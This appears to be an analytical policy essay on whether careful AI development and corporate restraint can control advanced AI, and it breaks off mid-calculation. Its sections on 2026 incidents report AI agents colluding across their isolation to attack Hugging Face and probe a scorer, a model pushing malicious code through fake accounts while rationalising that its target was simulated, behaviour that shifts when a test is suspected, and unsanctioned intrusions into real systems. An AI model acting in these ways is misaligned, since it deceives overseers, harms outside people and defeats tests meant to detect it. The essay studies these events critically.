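A plan that needs everything to go right is more likely to succeed if its possible failures are correlated, because they are then concentrated in fewer scenarios. But the same correlation makes backups less reliable, because they tend to fail just when people need them. So optimists who cite correlation to answer the objection that they need too many conditions should also have less faith in layers of protection.

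Conditions can also conflict. For example, wide access to models makes it harder to keep them from terrorists. If each of the eight conditions failed in a tenth of cases, and no two ever failed together, the chance that all of them held would be only 0.2. But one decision can improve many conditions at once. A law that made every company accept the same delay would reduce the pressure to cut corners on testing, security and evaluation, so it could matter far more than readers would expect from its single row in the table.

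### Four questions in dispute

The two sides could adopt most of the decisions they share and still disagree on four questions:

1. **Can careful development keep AI systems under control?** Amodei thinks it can, while Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods would fail however careful the developer. The AI Futures Project calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects self-improving AI to overcome the limits on which they rely.
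2. **Will companies hold back when it costs them?** Shah expected self-interest to make developers careful, but in *AI 2027* the company gives way to competition.
3. **How long a slowdown is needed, and must rivals join it?** Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China is likely to last.
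4. **Who will control advanced AI, and who will gain from it?** Zuckerberg expects personal superintelligence to spread power widely, while Davidson and colleagues fear a coup and Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual loss of influence.

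## Whether careful development can keep AI systems under control

Optimists and safety researchers disagree about what careful development can achieve, though neither group thinks careless development is safe. Optimists such as Amodei claim that before any model can do irreversible harm, its developers will be able either to make it respect the limits they set or to detect that it doesn't. This claim can hold even if today's methods are too weak for later models, as long as better methods arrive in time. It can also hold if models misbehave, as long as the early failures are small and visible.

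Critics such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz reply that aligning a system much more capable than people is an unsolved scientific problem, and that success with weaker models may not carry over. A model that would stay within its limits even if it could escape them can behave exactly like one that is too weak to escape, until both become stronger.

Optimists and safety researchers both expect carelessness to cause accidents, so an accident caused by a flaw in a sandbox does not favor either view. Better evidence is how models behave when they understand a limit and could break it, and whether a remedy that works on one generation of models also works on the next.

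### Assertion and argument

Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He also complains that Amodei merely asserts it, which is a fair description of the November essay. Amodei's examples show that bad choices make AI more dangerous, but not that good choices make it safe.

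Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report bases this on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, the particular way the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It argues separately that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

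Anthropic can repeat this argument for each new model, with new evidence, and hold a model back if the argument fails. So Amodei doesn't have to prove today that a superintelligence will be safe, just as the makers of propeller planes didn't have to prove the safety of jets. This is a good reply because it replaces one untestable claim about all future systems with a series of testable claims about individual models.

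However, experience with earlier models can't provide much confidence by itself. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a new generation will turn out well. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n successes and no failures, the chance of another success is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good generations in a row, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one is also good at 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low if a failure could be irreversible. The rule also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which the critics deny. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Confidence therefore has to rest mainly on the other three grounds, which depend on how well people can test models.

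### What OpenAI's agents did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. They mostly discussed how to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. On July 11, hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

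About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 already active on their message board, over 90% joined quickly. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without the filters that normally block hacking.

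An optimist can argue that OpenAI could fix the problems in this account without a scientific discovery, by removing the impossible tasks, isolating the agents properly and monitoring them more closely. These repairs would have stopped the attack. But they don't explain why nearly all the agents on the board joined an attack that they recognised as wrong, and an agent isn't aligned if it behaves well only when it is confined.

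The incident also weakens Barak's hope that models can monitor each other without conspiring. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the behaviour may have arisen because the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, changing the training might solve the problem. METR could not check this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. Answering those two questions would do the most to show whether the incident resulted from poor practice or from gaps in the science.

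METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Since Sol was also one of the models under investigation, METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. The evidence for the attack is strong, but the descriptions of the agents' reasoning are less certain.

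### The July test in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tested several models on the same hacking challenge, for 122 runs in total, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to Claude Mythos 5, a model the company offers only to invited organisations.

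In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the run in a simulation from just before the attack. To the model's summary of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

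After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm; the exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

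Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

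The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it.

This is better evidence for the critics than the Hugging Face attack, because the researchers changed what the model knew and checked whether its behaviour changed. Mythos 5 could judge the attack correctly and carried it out anyway. Developers who teach a model to judge a situation correctly may still have to make it act on that judgement during a long task.

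### Better scores and more suspicion

Optimists can point out that later models did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, between two and five times each. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
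|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
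| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The score fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, as optimists would expect if careful developers find and fix problems. But two models can have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, as one would expect if they had become capable enough to make an attack work. But GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

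A low score in these challenges also didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 were among the models that frequently attacked in the replay of the original incident. The replay started with an attack already under way, so these models may have been better at not starting an attack than at stopping one.

Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later, better-behaved Anthropic models suggested this much more often. So AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

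A simple model shows how much it could matter. Suppose an AI system never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks with probability r. If it suspects a test in a share s of cases, its overall attack rate is

r × (1 − s)

Suppose an AI system never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 97% of test runs, testers will see an attack rate of 0.3%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, it will attack 9.5% of the time there. (These numbers are invented.) A system that attacks 0.3% of the time everywhere would get the same test score, but it would attack about thirty times less often in real use.

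Testers could look only at runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they do. Removing the cause of the suspicion and testing again, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, would be more convincing.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on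 examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

This review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

The verdict supports Anthropic, but the reasoning gives little support to Amodei's wider claim. Both sides would agree that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe. Careful development deserves credit for the low risk only if the risk stays low once models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

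The limits of AI capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much better access to the company's data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, so the main reason for METR's reassurance may not hold for long.

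Amodei shares this worry. He wrote in September that agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Whether the incidents worked as warning shots

These failures could serve as warning shots only if people noticed them, and how quickly they did so varied enormously.

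| Incident | When it happened | Detection and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 |
| Agents in AISI's test act against real people and organisations | July | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, contained the incident within about an hour, and published a report on August 4 |
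| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic searched old transcripts and disclosed the incidents on July 30 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters another outside system | January | Anthropic found the incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR |

AISI acted quickly once its staff saw a sign of trouble, but OpenAI took longer to get its agents under control. They had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out.

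The Anthropic incidents are the least reassuring. All four happened in hacking tests that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet after telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Optimists were right that failures would come while the damage was still small, but some of these failures were found only because people looked for them.

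There had also been smaller warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented dozens of incidents, according to The Decoder. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the documents it publishes with its models but had not yet fixed them, which counts against Shah's expectation that developers would fix the problems they noticed.

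The July incidents did change what people did:

- AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. It is building real-time monitoring and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.
- OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and let METR investigate. METR then had Anthropic's agreement for an investigation of its incidents too.
- Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.
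- Two months after the attack, six companies promised in the White House accord to make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.

The incidents helped change at least one company leader's mind about the pace of development. They worked as warnings about containment, but less well as warnings about alignment. Better sandboxes and monitoring should prevent similar agents from doing the same thing again, but developers still have to learn how to train agents that respect a limit when they could break it.

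### Results that would move each side

The evidence so far gives optimists good reason to expect that developers can reduce known kinds of misbehaviour in current models, but much less reason to expect the same methods to work on far more capable models. Several experiments could produce better evidence.

| Experiment | Result that should reassure critics | Result that should worry optimists |
|---|---|---|
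| Remove the cause of a model's suspicion of tests, then run new scenarios written by outsiders | Attack rates stay near zero | Attack rates rise as suspicion falls |
| Fix a set of alignment methods in advance and apply them unchanged to a much more capable model | The methods work as well as before | The methods fail in ways nobody predicted |
| Have one team train hidden flaws into models and another team look for them | The searchers keep finding the flaws as models improve | They miss more of them with each generation |
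| Ask outside evaluators why a strong model is safe | They credit its alignment and the safeguards | They can still point only to what it cannot do |

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every result in the second column and remain worried, because each experiment uses a model that people can still stop. But repeated success across large increases in capability should at least make them less certain of disaster. Optimists can also explain away almost any incident, by blaming it on a mistake in the sandbox or settings. They could no longer do so if a developer stated beforehand what careful practice required, an outside evaluator confirmed that the developer had done all of it, and the model still caused serious harm.

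## Whether companies will hold back when it costs them

Testing a model carefully does little good if its developer ignores the results. Nearly every optimistic position depends on some company delaying or withholding a valuable model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the company sees the warning signs and votes to carry on. In practice, companies have weakened promises that would have bound them in advance, but in late 2026 Anthropic voluntarily accepted some costly delays.

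### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors didn't, but kept a narrower promise to delay development if it is in the lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody if competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the careless ones would set the pace.

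A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping then makes sense only if it might lead the rivals to stop too. Let s be the chance of that, and suppose (this number is invented) that the chance of a good outcome is 95% if everyone stops. Stopping is better when

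0.95 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s) > 0.8

This requires s to be above 0.57, which is a lot to expect from one company's example.

But every company can reason this way. If each company's leaders believe it is safer than its rivals, they will all keep developing the technology, however dangerous they think it is. The argument therefore supports rules that bind every company, which Amodei now wants, more than it supports trusting any one company's judgement.

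On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, launched a protest against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The organisers had the February decision in mind, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Soares and Yampolskiy signed, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

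Anthropic did weaken its pledge in February, but it announced the change, so "quietly" is unfair. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

### Three delays in November

Twelve days after the protest, Amodei announced new examples of restraint:

- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and work as an assistant.
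- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining by six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would postpone it further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

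Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on reinforcement learning anyway. Someone replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose it. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but a company could describe a gap already in its schedule as a sacrifice without lying.

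The pause in releases is the easiest of the three steps to check, because customers can see whether Anthropic releases a new model. It also costs the company sales. But the pause mainly guards against misuse by customers and does little to stop a model from causing harm inside the company.

### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Internal tests had shown the models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared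 that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say how many of their colleagues share their fears. But the sources know things outsiders don't, and their fears suggest executives have not yet convinced some of their own staff. The report also shows why withholding a model from customers can be weak restraint. A company can still benefit from an unreleased model, as Anthropic did when one of its mathematicians used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies will find it hardest to stop using a suspect model in their own research, where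 it may be most valuable.

### What makes a promise credible

A promise to hold back is more credible if it has four features.

Without a threshold fixed in advance, a company can decide that each new model falls just short of the danger point. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. Anthropic seems never to have made this a firm public commitment, so nobody could hold the company to it. Some companies have since done better. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction.

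A measure of how dangerous a model is needs to be hard to game. A developer could ask novices to carry out a simulated biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. This measures the danger directly, but the result depends on how hard the testers try to get dangerous help from the model, so a company that wants to pass can try less hard.

**An outside check.** Somebody other than the company has to be able to see whether it has crossed the threshold.

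**A cost for breaking the promise.** A company that cares only about money will keep its word if

gain from breaking it < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose breaking a promise is worth $1 billion to a company and outsiders have a 25% chance of noticing. To deter the company, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $4 billion. If evaluators raised the chance to 80%, a loss of just over $1.25 billion would be enough. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation would be far too small in either case, so most of the loss would have to come from customers, staff, investors or much stronger laws.

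Anthropic's original pledge had thresholds, but the company could rewrite it at any time, and the only penalty for doing so was criticism. Companies probably usually rewrite voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has tried to provide a shared measure in its plan for common limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track how well it predicts text, which is what perplexity measures. He proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Before crossing one, developers might have to build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

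A short example shows how the measure works. Suppose a model reads a three-word text and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product of these is 0.1, so

log-perplexity = −(1/3) × ln(0.1) ≈ 0.77

perplexity = exp(0.77) ≈ 2.15

OpenAI publishes its models' log-perplexity, also called loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability that its models give to the correct next piece of text has risen from 37% to over 45%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what those capabilities will be.

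Companies can't compare their scores directly. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 1/4. If the model treats the word as one piece, its perplexity is 4. If it splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is only 2, though its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more pieces than OpenAI's do. A limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic look much closer to the threshold. Barak and two others replied that developers could easily adjust for this, presumably with a method such as measuring the loss per character.

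A limit on perplexity would catch many improvements in training efficiency that a limit on computing power, the measure many existing rules use, would miss. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

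### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. The table uses figures from Kaplan's post, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's own index.

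| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

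Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The company would give up almost nothing by doing this.

He also fears that the limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better ways of training models. They could then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

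These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also asked for other measurements. Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the dangers more closely than loss does, but each has a weakness. A company can make a model do badly on a test, a model that can evade monitoring may also hide that it can, and outsiders can measure the speed of research only if the company shows them its data. Using several measures would help, because a company would have to game all of them.

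Kaplan's figures show that reinforcement learning apparently added 22 points to the model's score between GPT-4o and o3 without improving its loss. If it can do that, Kaplan's own company, Anthropic, can make considerable progress during its six-week break from pretraining.

Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has worked out when to raise a limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if resuming is safe. Developers who can't agree beforehand on what evidence they need will have to decide while an expensive model is waiting and competitors are close behind.

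### How embedded evaluators are working

Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says the evaluators will monitor how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Monitoring computing power could help show whether the pause in pretraining is real, because evaluators could compare how much Anthropic had planned to use for pretraining with what it did with that power instead.

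Amodei says this work has begun. OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has announced a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations". The announcement is on the same website as Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

The most informative example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had a high level of access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and identify which conclusions depended on the hidden evidence.

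Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. For now they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement, especially if several evaluators see the same evidence and can disagree in public. A government inspector with the right to see everything could add a further check without making the secrets public.

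The table applies the four features to recent promises.

| Promise | Threshold | Measure | Outside check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | Dangerous abilities, set in advance | Mostly the company's own tests | Weak | Criticism |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | "A higher standard" of alignment and security | Unclear | Evaluators, if they can report on it | Criticism, or exposure by staff |
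| Anthropic's pause in releases | Better filters against misuse | Tests of the filters | Anyone can see a release | Criticism |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Any model that advances the frontier | Days are easy to count, but "advances" is open to dispute | Evaluators | Little, since it is an experiment |
| OpenAI's common limits | Not yet chosen | Perplexity and other measurements | Not yet chosen | None proposed |

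### Whether competition spreads good practice

Amodei believes that competition can make companies more careful, and the past few months provide some evidence for this. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of the month six companies had accepted outside auditors or evaluators in the White House accord. OpenAI published its loss figures in November even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, this showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Kokotajlo remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was "responding in kind".

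In these cases, companies mostly adopted each other's openness, which sets a company back much less than delay does. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman called for limits on superintelligence hours after Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model. Altman proposed that everyone accept a limit later, whereas Anthropic had already accepted a delay.

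There is also evidence that competition erodes good practice. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would stop assessing before release whether its models could manipulate people or help to swing elections. In the same revision, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's decision the following February also depended on what rivals might do. Both companies had written this dependence into their policies, although Altman has since said, as Stanciuc reports, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

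These cases suggest that companies copy practices that improve their reputation and require little sacrifice, but loosen commitments that could make them fall behind competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence against this pattern, but it is a single case, and rivals have not yet shown that they will do the same.

### Conduct to watch for

Several decisions in the coming months could strengthen or weaken the case that companies will hold back:

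- **Anthropic's next pretraining run.** Anthropic would gain credibility by publishing the standard it set, letting an evaluator confirm that it had met it, and waiting longer if it had not. Starting in January without explaining what had improved would suggest that the calendar had decided the matter.
- **OpenAI's first limit.** A number agreed before any company's model comes close to it would count in OpenAI's favour. It would count against the company if it kept proposing the idea while its own loss passed 0.7.
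- **A bad report from an evaluator.** A company that lets evaluators publish serious criticism, and then changes its plans, shows that the check works. Heavier redactions or the removal of a critical evaluator would show the opposite.
- **A revised policy.** Companies have good reasons to update their rules as they learn. But if they keep loosening a rule shortly before a new model would break it, outsiders should stop relying on such rules.
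- **A finished model that fails its tests.** Delaying a model that does not exist yet is easier than shelving one that is ready to earn money. The best evidence for the optimists would be a company that stopped using such a model even in its own research, while a competitor was about to overtake it.

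## How long a slowdown is needed and whether rivals must join

Amodei believes that a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. China would probably overtake the United States long before then, so the group wants an international agreement, whereas Amodei puts much less weight on one.

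### What the time is for

Amodei wants developers to use the extra time to study the failures of today's models and correct them in the next generation. He says that if companies slow down together, they need not give up their commercial advantage or the American lead, and that the public would have more time to decide how to use AI.

Lifland sets a higher bar, wanting researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He doubts they are only a year or two from this, even with AI speeding up the research, and calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous". He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing, while looking for ways to slow China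 down.

Their disagreement about China follows from their disagreement about time. Put simply,

calendar years needed = years of work at human speed ÷ speedup from AI

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remaining alignment work would take people ten years and that the United States could slow down for 18 months before China caught up. Someone who expects AI to make alignment research ten times as fast would conclude that the work needs one year, so the United States could slow down alone. If they expected AI only to double the speed, they would conclude that it needs five years and that China would have to slow down too. Two people can therefore disagree about whether China must join even if they agree about everything else, including China's intentions.

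Researchers could test the speedup by choosing unsolved alignment problems in advance and timing how long teams take to solve them with and without AI. Determining how much work remains would be much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the problems superintelligence will raise.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Lifland's group has used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several proposals. The model's first milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

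| Proposal | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The first row assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The second row assumes that Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait until the milestones arrive, though it has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

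Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because they used the same model, their result is a check on the calculation, not independent evidence that the model is right.

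Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period buys so little because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose better models double the speed of research every six months (another invented figure). A team using models that are two months out of date works at

2^(−2/6) ≈ 0.79

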